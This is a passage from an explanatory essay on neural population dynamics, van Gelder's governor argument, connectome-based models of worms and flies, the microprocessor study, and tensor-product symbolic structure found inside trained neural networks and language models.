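Here r is the neurons' firing and u is input from outside the motor cortex. The first equation explains firing by what it stands for, and the second by the firing a moment earlier. In the second, the activity doesn't have to stand for anything, and a neuron's preference for a direction may be incidental. The Simons Foundation (2020) traces this idea back to at least 1992, but testing it required recordings from many neurons.

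### Why some matrices produce rotation

The simplest dynamical system of this kind has no outside input, and its rate of change equals a matrix times its state:

dx/dt = Mx

The state x lists each neuron's activity relative to its average, so the numbers can be negative. The matrix M is a table of the effects that neurons have on one another. With two neurons, one choice of M gives:

dx₁/dt = −k x₂

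dx₂/dt = k x₁

The first neuron pushes the second up, and the second pushes the first down. When the first is active, the second rises. As the second rises, it drives the first below its average, which then pulls the second down too, and so on. If k is 12.6 per second, the state goes round in a circle twice a second. Two different starting states give:

| Time | Reach A (x₁, x₂) | Reach B (x₁, x₂) |
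|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 125 ms | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| 250 ms | (−1, 0) | (0, −2) |
| 375 ms | (0, −1) | (2, 0) |

The state moves in a circle because its change is always at right angles to it. If the two neurons excited each other instead, with +k in both equations, both activities would keep rising from (1, 0). Pure rotation needs a skew-symmetric matrix, in which any two neurons have equal and opposite effects on each other.

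The table also shows how one rule could produce many movements. Suppose the second neuron drives a muscle. In reach A, the muscle gets its strongest push after 125 ms. In reach B, it gets a push twice that strong at the start. On this account, preparing a movement means setting the starting state, much as you choose how far to pull back a pendulum before you let go.

### What the recordings showed

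Churchland and colleagues analysed 469 single neurons from four monkeys, plus 364 further units from implanted arrays in two of them. The monkeys saw a target, waited for a signal and then reached, either straight or round a barrier. Each of the nine data sets had between 27 and 108 types of reach, and the team averaged the firing for each type.

They first reduced the activity to the six patterns that accounted for most of its variation. Then they found the skew-symmetric matrix that best predicted how these patterns changed, a method they called jPCA. In the plane where rotation was strongest, the state turned in the same direction for every reach a monkey made, even when the reaches went in opposite directions. This plane captured 28% of the variation on average, and the two or three planes with rotation together captured 50–70%. The rotations lasted only about one to one and a half cycles,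 at up to 2.5 cycles per second.

The skew-symmetric matrix fitted the changes nearly as well as the best matrix of any kind. It did poorly on simulated neurons that coded for the hand's velocity, or for a mixture of position, velocity and acceleration. The monkeys' muscle activity also showed only weak rotation. Yet the sum of two rotations, one fast and one slow, could reproduce the activity of a shoulder muscle with correlations of 0.97–0.99. Rotation in the brain could therefore produce movements that don't repeat.

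Comparing fast and slow reaches provided a sharper test. If the neurons coded for the movement, their activity should unfold faster when the hand moves faster. In the dynamical model, the activity rotates at a fixed speed and only the size of the rotation changes. In the two monkeys tested, the rotations were larger for fast reaches but no quicker. In one monkey they were slightly slower, at 8.8 radians per second compared with 9.8 for slow reaches.

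### Can simple delays explain the rotations?

Plotting the firing of two neurons that respond at different times can also produce a loop, even if neither neuron affects the other. For example, if one neuron's firing follows a sine wave and the other's follows a cosine, the plot is a circle.

In *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016) simulated 200 neurons that coded only for velocity, each with its own time lag. The lags had a standard deviation of 72 ms, close to values measured in real neurons. jPCA then found rotations about as strong as those in the monkeys. Churchland and colleagues had left such lags out of their simulated codes, which biased their comparison toward the dynamical view.

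Michaels and colleagues replied with a stricter test. For each neuron separately, they shuffled which response belonged to which reach, while keeping the overall correlations between neurons about the same. The rotations remained in the simulated code, because a neuron's lag is the same for every reach. They disappeared in the dynamical model, where all the neurons share one starting state for each reach. The rotations in the monkey data also depended on the correct pairing of responses and reaches, which favours the dynamical model.

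Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) were not persuaded. In *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, they reanalysed one of Churchland and colleagues' data sets and found that the neurons peaked in roughly the same order whatever the reach. They then simulated neurons that shared only this kind of ordering with motor cortex, each peaking a millisecond after the one before. jPCA still returned circles, provided that the whole sequence started earlier for some reaches than for others. They also argued that shuffling can make reaches so alike that jPCA fails for technical reasons, since it normally subtracts the average response first. When they delayed half of the shuffled reaches by 100 ms, the circles came back.

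This is a good reason not to treat a circle on a plot as evidence of a mechanism, but it is a weaker objection to the dynamical view as a whole. Churchland and colleagues had aligned their data to the start of each movement, so shared delays of 100 ms are unlikely to have produced their result. A fixed order of firing also needs an explanation, and a chain of neurons that excite one another in turn would itself be a dynamical system. However, activity doesn't rotate in every motor area. Lara, Cunningham and Churchland (2018), in *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex*, found different dynamics in the supplementary motor area, although neurons there also respond in complex ways during reaches.

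Later work has made the original equation look too simple. *Reach-dependent reorientation of rotational dynamics in motor cortex* (2024) found that the plane of rotation differs between reaches, which a single fixed matrix can't explain. Feedback from the body may also contribute to the rotations. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, when loads pushed monkeys' arms out of position, rotations appeared in both the motor cortex and the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the limb. Such feedback can't explain the first 150 ms or so of the rotation in Churchland and colleagues' data, because the hand had not yet moved, but it could shape what follows.

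The function of the rotations is also still unclear. *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog* (2026) reconstructed movements using only the rotating part of the activity in a robot's controller and in monkey recordings. The reconstructed movements swung from side to side across the path to the target, which suggests that rotation adjusts the path sideways.

*Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) links rotation in brain activity to behaviour in mice. The researchers developed a method that searches directly for rotation, without averaging over trials, and applied it to the cortex of 25 resting mice. The rotation they found accounted for only 0.6% of the variation in activity. But when the mice later heard a tone that signalled them to pull a lever, the point the rotation had reached helped predict whether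 they would pull it. The plane in which the activity rotated gave a stronger prediction than nearly all of 2,000 randomly chosen planes. The researchers chose this plane without using behavioural data, so they couldn't have picked it to fit the lever pulls. Like the reaching results, though, this is a correlation. A direct test would push the activity to another point in its cycle and see whether the response changes as predicted.

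### The steam engine governor

In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder had drawn a much wider conclusion from dynamical systems. His example was the governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed when its load or steam supply changes. An engineer might solve this problem with a program that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a new setting for the steam valve, adjusts the valve and starts again.

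The actual governor does none of this. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged, weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, which partly closes the valve and slows the engine. When it slows down, the arms drop and let in more steam. For a given engine speed ω, the angle θ of the arms obeys:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

The three terms are the outward swing, gravity and friction. n relates the spindle's speed to the engine's, l is the length of the arms, g is the strength of gravity and r is the amount of friction. At a steady speed, the arms settle where the first two terms cancel. Arms half a metre long hang at about 38° when the spindle turns at 5 radians per second and at 57° when it turns at 6.

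Van Gelder argued that the governor contains no symbols and no separate steps. The engine's speed and the angle of the governor's arms affect each other continuously and at the same time, which differential equations describe better than any list of operations. He suggested that thinking might work in the same way, and that researchers had assumed it was computation because they could not imagine an alternative.

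People can comfortably move both index fingers either in mirror image or in parallel when they wag them slowly. As they speed up, the parallel pattern becomes unstable, and their fingers slip into the mirror pattern. The psychologist Scott Kelso and his colleagues described this with one short equation for the timing between the fingers. The switch doesn't require a separate step in which the brain decides to make it.

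Critics answer that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed. Each steady speed has its own angle, and the valve responds to the speed only through that angle. Van Gelder replied that the relationship is too subtle for the word "representation", because angle and speed constantly affect each other. This reply seems weak, since a thermostat's thermometer also affects the temperature it measures, by switching the heating on and off. But the angle isn't a symbol in the sense that matters here, because it isn't discrete and doesn't combine with anything.

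A more serious objection is that the speed the governor controls acts on it all the time. An ant that returns to yesterday's food, or a monkey that reverses a remembered list, has to respond to something that is no longer there, so something inside the animal has to stand in for it. This stand-in could be a dynamical state, as in a ring attractor, but the governor is not evidence that these animals can do without representations.

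Describing a system well with differential equations also doesn't rule out that it runs an algorithm, since the voltages in a laptop obey differential equations too. In *Theories of structure versus theories of change* (1998), Mitchell replied to van Gelder that a full account of thinking will need both kinds of description. She saw the important task as explaining how information-processing structures can emerge in a dynamical system.

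### Do brains compute at all?

The dispute continues. In The Transmitter's *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), a podcast episode from December, Paul Middlebrooks asked the neuroscientists Luiz Pessoa and Xaq Pitkow and the philosopher Luis Favela whether researchers should use the word "computation" for brain activity at all. The three guests do very different research.

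Favela, the philosopher, argues against the metaphor of the brain as a computer in a paper with Kelty-Stephen, Cisek and colleagues (2022). Pitkow runs the Lab for the Algorithmic Brain at Carnegie Mellon University, and in an earlier episode from The Transmitter (2025) he discussed his search for principles behind the brain's algorithms. Pessoa argues in his 2022 book *The Entangled Brain* that brain areas are so interwoven that researchers can rarely assign a mental function to a single area. If he is right, it will be hard to match each step of an algorithm to its own piece of tissue, though the brain could still be computing.

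In The Transmitter's excerpt from his 2026 book, *The brain in theory*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues more specifically that neither a brain nor a person is literally a computer. His reason is that a computer is programmable, meaning that it follows the instructions a user gives it. Networks of model neurons can carry out any computation if someone wires them suitably, but so can a pile of transistors, which is not a computer. Brette is right that the theoretical power of neural networks doesn't make the brain programmable. But people do follow instructions, as the volunteers who memorised swaps and branches did, so "not programmable" fits a fly much better than a person.

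Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as computing. A useful definition is that a system computes if its job is to turn some information into other information by a rule, whatever the medium. This is narrower than counting every rule-governed change, which would include the governor and nearly everything else, making it uninformative to say that brains compute. It is broader than counting only operations on digital symbols, which the evidence that Piccinini collected suggests brains mostly don't perform. The fly's compass clearly computes by this definition, because it adds vectors. The motor cortex is a harder case because its job is to move an arm, and it might do that without calculating anything, as an engine does its job. But it also has to turn the sight of a target into a suitable starting state, which looks much more like computing.

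### Dynamics that carry out an algorithm

Researchers can work out the dynamics of artificial networks in full, so they can use them to test whether dynamical and algorithmic descriptions exclude each other. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks and looked for fixed points, the states in which a network remains as long as its input is constant. Together, the fixed points guide how the network's activity changes over time.

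In one task, the network had to remember a direction and then respond in that direction, and in another it had to respond in the opposite direction. An extra input indicated which task applied. While the network received the direction, this input moved an unstable fixed point, which acted like a ridge, so that the activity ran down one side in the first task and down the other in the second. Both tasks then used the same ring attractor to hold the direction of the response.

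Driscoll and colleagues call such reusable pieces of dynamics "dynamical motifs". Other motifs included rotations and decision boundaries. Networks shared motifs between tasks even when they had far more units than they needed, so the sharing wasn't just due to a shortage of units. In networks whose units could only have positive activity, each motif depended on a particular cluster of units, and disabling a cluster impaired only some abilities. After learning one set of tasks, networks could learn related ones quickly by rearranging motifs they already had.

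*Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* built on this by giving a network a separate signal, modelled on the brain chemicals that adjust how circuits respond, and studying how it reconfigured the dynamics from task to task. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* included the 15 tasks in a standard test of methods for inferring a system's dynamics from its activity. The colour and movement subspaces that Tafazoli and colleagues found in monkeys across more than one task may be a biological counterpart, though the team did not map the fixed points behind them.

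The two direction tasks can easily be described as an algorithm: take in the direction, reverse it if the task requires, hold it, then respond. The landscape explains how the network carries out each step. Both describe the same events, at different levels in Marr's scheme. The algorithm makes it easier to see which tasks should share parts, while the landscape makes it easier to predict how a small disturbance will change the response and when it will matter most. The network that draws one shape several times and then another can also be described in both ways, because its activity follows smooth paths and obeys a rule. But neither network runs a program in the strict sense, because its procedures are in its connections.

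An algorithm is therefore worth looking for when neural activity passes through distinct stages that different tasks can share or reorder, as when monkeys swapped two remembered locations. During a reach, the activity has few such stages. *The Largest Response Component in the Motor Cortex Reflects Movement Timing* found that the biggest part of the response reflects when the monkey moves rather than which movement it makes, as you might expect if a common trigger releases whatever state the monkey has prepared. An algorithm for reaching would consist of little more than "prepare, then go", and the equations would provide nearly all of the explanation.

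## A microprocessor, a crab's ganglion and a worm: when every part is known

Neuroscientists record from only a small fraction of the motor cortex, so missing data might explain why they disagree about it. For a few smaller systems, researchers know nearly every part and connection. If knowing all the parts revealed the algorithm or program, these systems should be easy to explain.

### A chip that plays Donkey Kong

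The fairest test of neuroscience's methods is to try them on a system that definitely runs programs. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied them to the MOS 6502, a processor found in early home computers and, in an almost identical version, in Atari's games console. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out the connections between its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches). The resulting simulation tracks every transistor and can run the original games.

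Jonas and Kording simulated a microprocessor running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten seconds each, and treated each game as a behaviour. They knew that a good explanation would describe how the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (by adding two stored numbers, for example) and fetches the next one.

They began with lesions, the equivalent of damaging one part of a brain at a time. They fixed each transistor in the "on" position and checked whether each game could still draw its first picture.

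| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(These published counts add up to one more than 3,510.)

Each of the 186 transistors that mattered for only one game helps with some small operation, such as adding two binary digits, that any game might use, so none of them is a "Donkey Kong transistor" or a "Space Invaders transistor". Presumably each mattered for only one game because the other two games didn't need it before drawing their first picture.

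Neuroscientists also describe a neuron by its tuning curve, which shows how its firing depends on something in the outside world. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared every transistor's firing rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they picked out had a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. Their tuning probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

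Analyzing the chip's connections gave better results. An algorithm that sorts cells into types by their connections found several types of transistor in the part of the chip containing three of its registers. One type stored values between clock ticks, others mostly inverted signals, and another controlled the flow of data in and out of the registers. These roles are real, although the transistors are all physically alike. But you can't tell from a list of roles that the chip fetches instructions and carries them out in order.

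Jonas and Kording used dimensionality reduction to summarise the activity of all 3,510 transistors as six patterns, the same number that Churchland and colleagues used for the motor cortex. They compared the patterns with 25 signals that engineers had already identified in the chip. Two patterns followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. The clock ticks in the same way whatever the chip is computing, so we learn little about the computation by finding it, although a similar result in a brain would look like a major discovery.

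The average activity of whole regions of the chip also contained rhythms much like those in brains. These rhythms are by-products of the chip's computation, and the theta rhythm in monkeys' working memory may be a by-product too.

None of these methods could have found the games' programs in the wiring, because the chip is the same for all three games and each game's instructions are in its own memory. A perfect wiring diagram could at most reveal an architecture capable of running programs. To find the program, a researcher would also have to read the memory and work out how the instructions are encoded. A good test would be to change one instruction and see whether the game changes as expected. Jonas and Kording suggest something similar when they say that their lesions would have meant far more if they had also controlled the code the chip was running.

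### Was it a fair test?

One objection is that brains differ from chips. Neurons are graded and noisy, work in parallel and have far more inputs than transistors. They also evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502 in a few years. But according to an article from The Atlantic, excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, these differences should make the chip much easier to understand than a brain.

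The chip is easier to study than a brain because it is smaller, free of noise and easier to experiment on, but it is harder in other ways. The same adder handles positions, scores and colours in quick succession, so its average activity mixes many unrelated calculations. Tuning curves are much more informative in a system like the fly's compass, where each neuron stands for the same heading from one moment to the next. The chip therefore shows that these methods can mislead, but not how often they mislead in brains.

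Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) raise a different objection in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*. They argue that ten seconds of a game with nobody playing is hardly behaviour, and that Jonas and Kording didn't test any hypothesis about how the games work. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first watch someone play, noting how the figures move, what earns points and how the game responds to the joystick. She would only then ask which parts of the chip produce this behaviour.

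Their best example of this approach is how animals locate sounds. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that signals from the two ears travel along nerve fibres with different delays to a row of detectors, each of which responds when two signals arrive together. If a sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds early, the detector that responds is the one whose fibres delay the left signal by an extra 100 microseconds. The position of the active detector therefore gives the direction of the sound. Researchers later found this arrangement in barn owls. As with the fly's compass, the theory came first, and Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone would have recognised the arrangement in owls without it.

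Jonas and Kording largely agree. They write that they could have searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) also concludes that their study lacked a theory rather than data, and makes the same criticism of current methods for interpreting AI systems.

But studying behaviour wouldn't have been enough either, because a chip with Donkey Kong built into its circuits would look the same to a player. The best clue that the chip runs a stored program is that the same chip plays three very different games.

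### Twenty million versions of a lobster's rhythm

Even if researchers find the right circuit in one animal, the next animal may have a different version of it. The best evidence comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. It produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern in which three groups of neurons (abbreviated PD, LP and PY) fire in turn.

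The core circuit has about a dozen neurons, and all its chemical synapses are inhibitory. The PD neurons and a pacemaker cell fire together and silence the LP and PY neurons. When this burst ends, the silenced cells rebound, and LP fires first because it recovers sooner. PY follows and helps to silence LP, and then the pacemaker starts the next cycle.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified circuit with one model cell for each group. They used five versions of the pacemaker cell, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in their electrical properties. Of the seven synapses between the cells, four could have any of five strengths and three could have any of six. The number of possible circuits was:

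5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

The team simulated all of them and compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters. The strictest standard required 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, to fall within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average.

| Standard | Circuits that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cells fire in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 features match real lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |

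The circuits that met the strict standard included all 150 combinations of model cells. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum, but the synapse from LP to PY was almost always weak, as it is in real animals. In one pair of circuits with nearly identical rhythms, every property the team compared differed by at least a factor of three.

Biologists call this degeneracy, meaning that different structures or settings produce much the same output. Later models have this property too. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes a set of model circuits whose cells all start and stop firing in the same order, even though seven of the circuits' 15 parameters vary over more than 94% of the permitted range.

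Simulations show only that real circuits could vary this much. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues challenged the conclusion using their own experiments and models. Prinz and colleagues cite measurements in which the same neuron's electrical properties varied severalfold between animals, so some of the variation is certainly real. But they point out that a living circuit must keep working when chemicals in the animal's body alter its cells and synapses, which might rule out many of the 452,516 solutions.

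### Does degeneracy threaten an algorithm?

Degeneracy is a serious problem for explanations that depend on particular values. Suppose a rhythm requires two strengths whose product is 12. One animal has strengths of 2 and 6, and another has 6 and 2. The averages are 4 and 4, whose product is 16, so a model built from the averages would fail even though both animals produce the rhythm. Neuroscientists who average measurements across animals risk this mistake.

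An algorithmic description, such as "The pacemaker silences both cells, LP recovers first, PY follows, repeat", can still be true of circuits with very different synapses, because it leaves the values out. Real animals seem to preserve this kind of structure. *Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics* reports that cycle length differs considerably between individuals, but each cell fires at about the same point in the cycle.

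This defence is limited because some of the successful circuits lacked one or more synapses entirely, so they may not all produce the rhythm by the same steps. Sound localisation is a clearer case, because gerbils and barn owls do it with different algorithms, according to Krakauer and colleagues.

Disturbing a circuit can reveal differences that its normal output hides. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into a rhythmic network, which shifts its timing in a way that depends on the connections between the cells. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) compared 100 pyloric models with similar rhythms and found that changes to the synapses generally did less harm than changes to the cells' own electrical properties. These tests fit Marr's advice to compare algorithms by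 how they fail.

### The worm whose wiring everyone knows

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers can identify each one from one animal to the next. They published most of its wiring diagram in 1986. Three decades later, Krakauer and colleagues still called our understanding of how this wiring produces behaviour "frustratingly incomplete".

One reason is that the wiring doesn't show where signals go. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured this directly. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active, then stimulated one neuron at a time and watched the others. In 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of those pairs, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

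They compared the results with a simulation based on the connectome. The simulation followed signals along every route through the network, because a neuron can affect another indirectly. The team scored its predictions with R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors if you always guess the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The connectome's predictions scored below 0, although pairs with strong predicted responses did tend to respond more. Adjusting the strength and sign of every known connection to fit the data improved the score, but the fit was still poor.

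Part of the explanation is that neurons also communicate without wires. They release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to cells with the right receptors. Stimulating a neuron called RID activated three types of neuron to which it has no direct connection. These responses were weaker or absent in mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way. In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023), Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues treat this signalling as a second network alongside the wired one.

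The wiring diagram also doesn't show whether some connections excite or inhibit. The neuron AFD can inhibit its partner AIY with the chemical glutamate, but its overall effect is to excite AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide.

The worms in this experiment were immobilised, and their genetic changes made them sluggish even when free to move, so healthy worms may send signals somewhat differently. The simulation also relied on assumptions about how each neuron responds, which could explain some of its errors. But the measured map predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the connectome did, so it contains information that the connectome lacks.

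More recent models combine wiring with other data. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulated stimulation of a core group of neurons and compared the responses with Randi and colleagues' map. Without any stimulus, the model settles into a state that favours crawling forwards, which is at least the beginning of a short description of how the network behaves.

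### Predicting a fly from its wiring

After the worm, a fly's connectome might seem unlikely to predict much. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,000 neurons of the fly brain with very simple model cells. The voltage v of each neuron follows:

dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / T

Here v_rest is the voltage at rest, T sets how quickly the voltage returns to it, and g is the input from other neurons. A neuron spikes when its voltage crosses a threshold. The spike changes g in each of the neuron's partners in proportion to the number of synapses between them, raising g if the spiking neuron is excitatory and lowering g if it is inhibitory. The team had to choose only one number, the strength per synapse, and took the others from the connectome and earlier research.

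Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons caused signals to spread to a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. With the connection strengths shuffled, this happened in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depends on the real wiring.

They then tested 106 types of neuron in living flies by activating each with light. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Four of the 95 types that it predicted would have no effect also made the fly extend its proboscis. The model was therefore right for 101 types, while always answering "no" would have been right for 92. Across 164 predictions of several kinds, 91% were correct, or 84% without this set of mostly easy cases.

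One prediction corrected the belief that a certain group of taste neurons attracts flies to low levels of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding. When the team activated them in real flies, the flies extended their proboscis less often to weak sugar, but strong sugar overcame the effect, as the model had predicted.

The simulation's failures were also informative. Its model neurons never fire without input, so it can't show what happens when a neuron silences another that is normally active. It also did poorly with a neuron that seems to use neuropeptides, for much the same reason that the worm's connectome fell short.

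The fly and worm results are compatible because the two teams asked different questions. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether activating or silencing a neuron would affect a particular response, along short routes from the senses to the muscles. Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons across the worm's head. A wiring map can be good enough for the first task but not the second.

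### Adding a task to the map

Detecting motion depends on the timing of each cell's response as well as on which cells connect. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network of 45,669 neurons using the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system. They didn't know how quickly each type responds or how strong its synapses are, which left 734 unknown numbers. They found these by training the network to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings from flies.

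They trained 50 networks and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. Taken together, the ten correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types prefers light or dark, and they identified the neurons known to detect the direction of motion. Networks with the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers predicted the preferences for light and dark well but the direction of motion poorly. Trained networks without the detailed wiring also did poorly. This strongly supports Krakauer and colleagues' view that researchers need to know what a circuit is for. The 50 networks also reached different values for the unknown numbers, so degeneracy appears here too.

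Researchers can sometimes propose what neurons do from their wiring. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, argued from wiring data alone that six cell types in the fly help it see shapes by responding to the orientation of edges. This was a prediction for others to test. It also relied on decades of theory about how visual neurons detect edges, so the wiring data weren't enough by themselves.

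### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In September 2026, researchers published the complete connectome of a male fly's central nervous system. It contains about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). Programmers soon posted videos in which a simulated fly appeared to play Doom or the rhythm game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most don't show a complete path from sensing to movement. The Beat Saber simulation had learned one piece of music and made little use of its visual input.

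A more serious project connects the wiring to a simulated body. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a Chinese report from that year's Society for Neuroscience meeting, describes how the team linked motor neurons to each of the fly's 96 leg muscles and sensory neurons to thousands of bristles and other sensors. When they prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in patterns similar to those in living flies. Activating the same neurons while the digital fly walked forwards made it turn.

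Realistic movement alone would be weak evidence that such a model is right. Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The digital sphinx*. They connected the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. Worms have no legs, but the result walked much like a fly because the training had made up for the wrong brain. The 2026 fly model's match with real neurons is therefore much better evidence for it than its walking is. A useful further check would be to swap in another animal's wiring, or to shuffle the connections as Shiu and colleagues did.

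A perfect simulation of a system doesn't necessarily explain it. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) treats understanding as a kind of compression, which a stored copy of the whole system doesn't provide. Jonas and Kording's perfect simulation of the 6502 gave them more data to explain. Shiu and colleagues came closer to an explanation by using their simulation to identify 47 neurons that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding, 14 of which also seem to be necessary for it. Their results suggest that the circuit follows a short rule: it adds the signals for sugar and water, subtracts the signal for bitterness, and extends the proboscis if the total is high enough. If that is roughly right, the circuit is more like a thermostat than a computer and has no stored program for the connectome to reveal.

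## Language models: symbolic structure found inside trained networks

Researchers can read and change every number in an artificial network, which nobody can yet do with every neuron in a living worm or fly. Jonas and Kording had the same access to their simulated microprocessor, but engineers had designed that chip and knew how it worked. Nobody designs the procedures inside a language model, because training adjusts its billions of connection weights until it predicts text well. Researchers then have to work out what structure has formed.

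McCoy, Soulos and colleagues looked for symbols in trained neural networks in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026). Paul Smolensky, one of the team, had proposed in the 1980s that a network could use the tensor product to bind items to roles. The networks in the study have no built-in tensor products, so if they bind items this way, they must have learned to.

### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

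The simplest networks in the study reverse a list of letters. Half of the network turns Q M Z into a vector of 64 numbers, and the other half turns that vector into Z M Q. The vector must somehow hold both the letters and their order. McCoy and colleagues tried to match it with this formula:

vector ≈ W(item₁ ⊗ role₁ + item₂ ⊗ role₂ + …) + b

The items are letters, and the roles are their places in the list. W is a table of weights that stretches, rotates and resizes the result, and b is a constant. A computer adjusts W, b and the item and role vectors until the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's vectors.

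The researchers then gave the network new lists, replaced its vectors with the formula's output and let the second half run as usual. If the network still produced the right letters in the right order, the formula had captured what the network needed. This test is harder to pass than a decoding test, because the network itself has to use the formula's output.

The formula can't fit just any network. If each letter's role is its place from the left, for example, the vectors have to obey this rule:

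vector(Q M Z) − vector(Q S) + vector(V S) = vector(V M Z)

The Qs and Ss cancel, leaving V, M and Z in the right places. A network could easily break this rule and still reverse lists.

McCoy and colleagues had to guess which roles a network uses, so they compared several possibilities:

| How the formula assigns roles | Role of Z in Q M Z C |
|---|---|
| From the left | Third |
| From the right | Second from the end |
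| From both ends | Third, and second from the end |
| By neighbours | Between M and C |
| Without order | Somewhere in the list |

The output was correct at least 99.98% of the time in all ten copies of the network when roles were counted from both ends. Counting from the right did nearly as well, but counting from the left did poorly, which makes sense for a network that has to start with the last letter. Roles based on neighbours did worse than roles counted from both ends, even though the formula had 729 of them instead of 21, so a large number of adjustable values is not enough for a good fit.

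The team repeated the test with four types of network and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and alternating letters from its two ends. With roles counted from both ends, average accuracy was 97.3% in the worst of the 12 cases and above 99% in all the others. The formula without order did badly in all 12 cases, but it worked fairly well on networks that sorted letters into alphabetical order, a task in which the original order doesn't matter. These networks seem to develop the structure their task requires.

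### Seven language models and four domains

A language model produces a vector at every layer for every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark), so a sentence has many vectors. McCoy and colleagues first studied the vector for the full stop, because the model has not received the whole sentence until then. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from this vector, then gave that network the formula's output in place of the vector.

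They did this for seven models, including versions of Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", reconstruction from the formula was perfect in all seven. For more complicated sentences, it was often better than reconstruction from the model's own vector. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, for example, accuracy was 96% with the formula and 71% with the model's vector. McCoy and colleagues think the model has an imperfect version of a clean structure, and the formula removes the imperfections. However, the formula may also do better because it starts from the exact words of the sentence, some of which the model's vector may have lost.

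This experiment can't show that language models use the structure, because a network that the researchers trained did the reconstructing. The researchers therefore ran a more demanding test on GPT-OSS alone. They replaced its vectors at all 25 layers, for every token whose vector varied between problems, and let GPT-OSS produce the answer.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-OSS's normal accuracy |
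|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Calculate 7 + −6 × 3 | Over 96% |
| Logic | Choose the conclusion that follows from two statements | 76% |
| Computer code | Predict the output of a short Python program | Over 96% |
| Language | Put a sentence into the passive | 94% |

Two more language tasks were forming questions and changing the tense, with normal accuracies above 96%. Replacing the vectors hardly affected performance, with the largest average loss being 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. In the most successful version of the formula, each token's vector contained that token and all the earlier ones, with roles specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object".

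### Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer

If the vectors really are sums of parts, it should be possible to change one part and leave the rest alone. Take the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". To move the adjective, the researchers subtract one term and add another:

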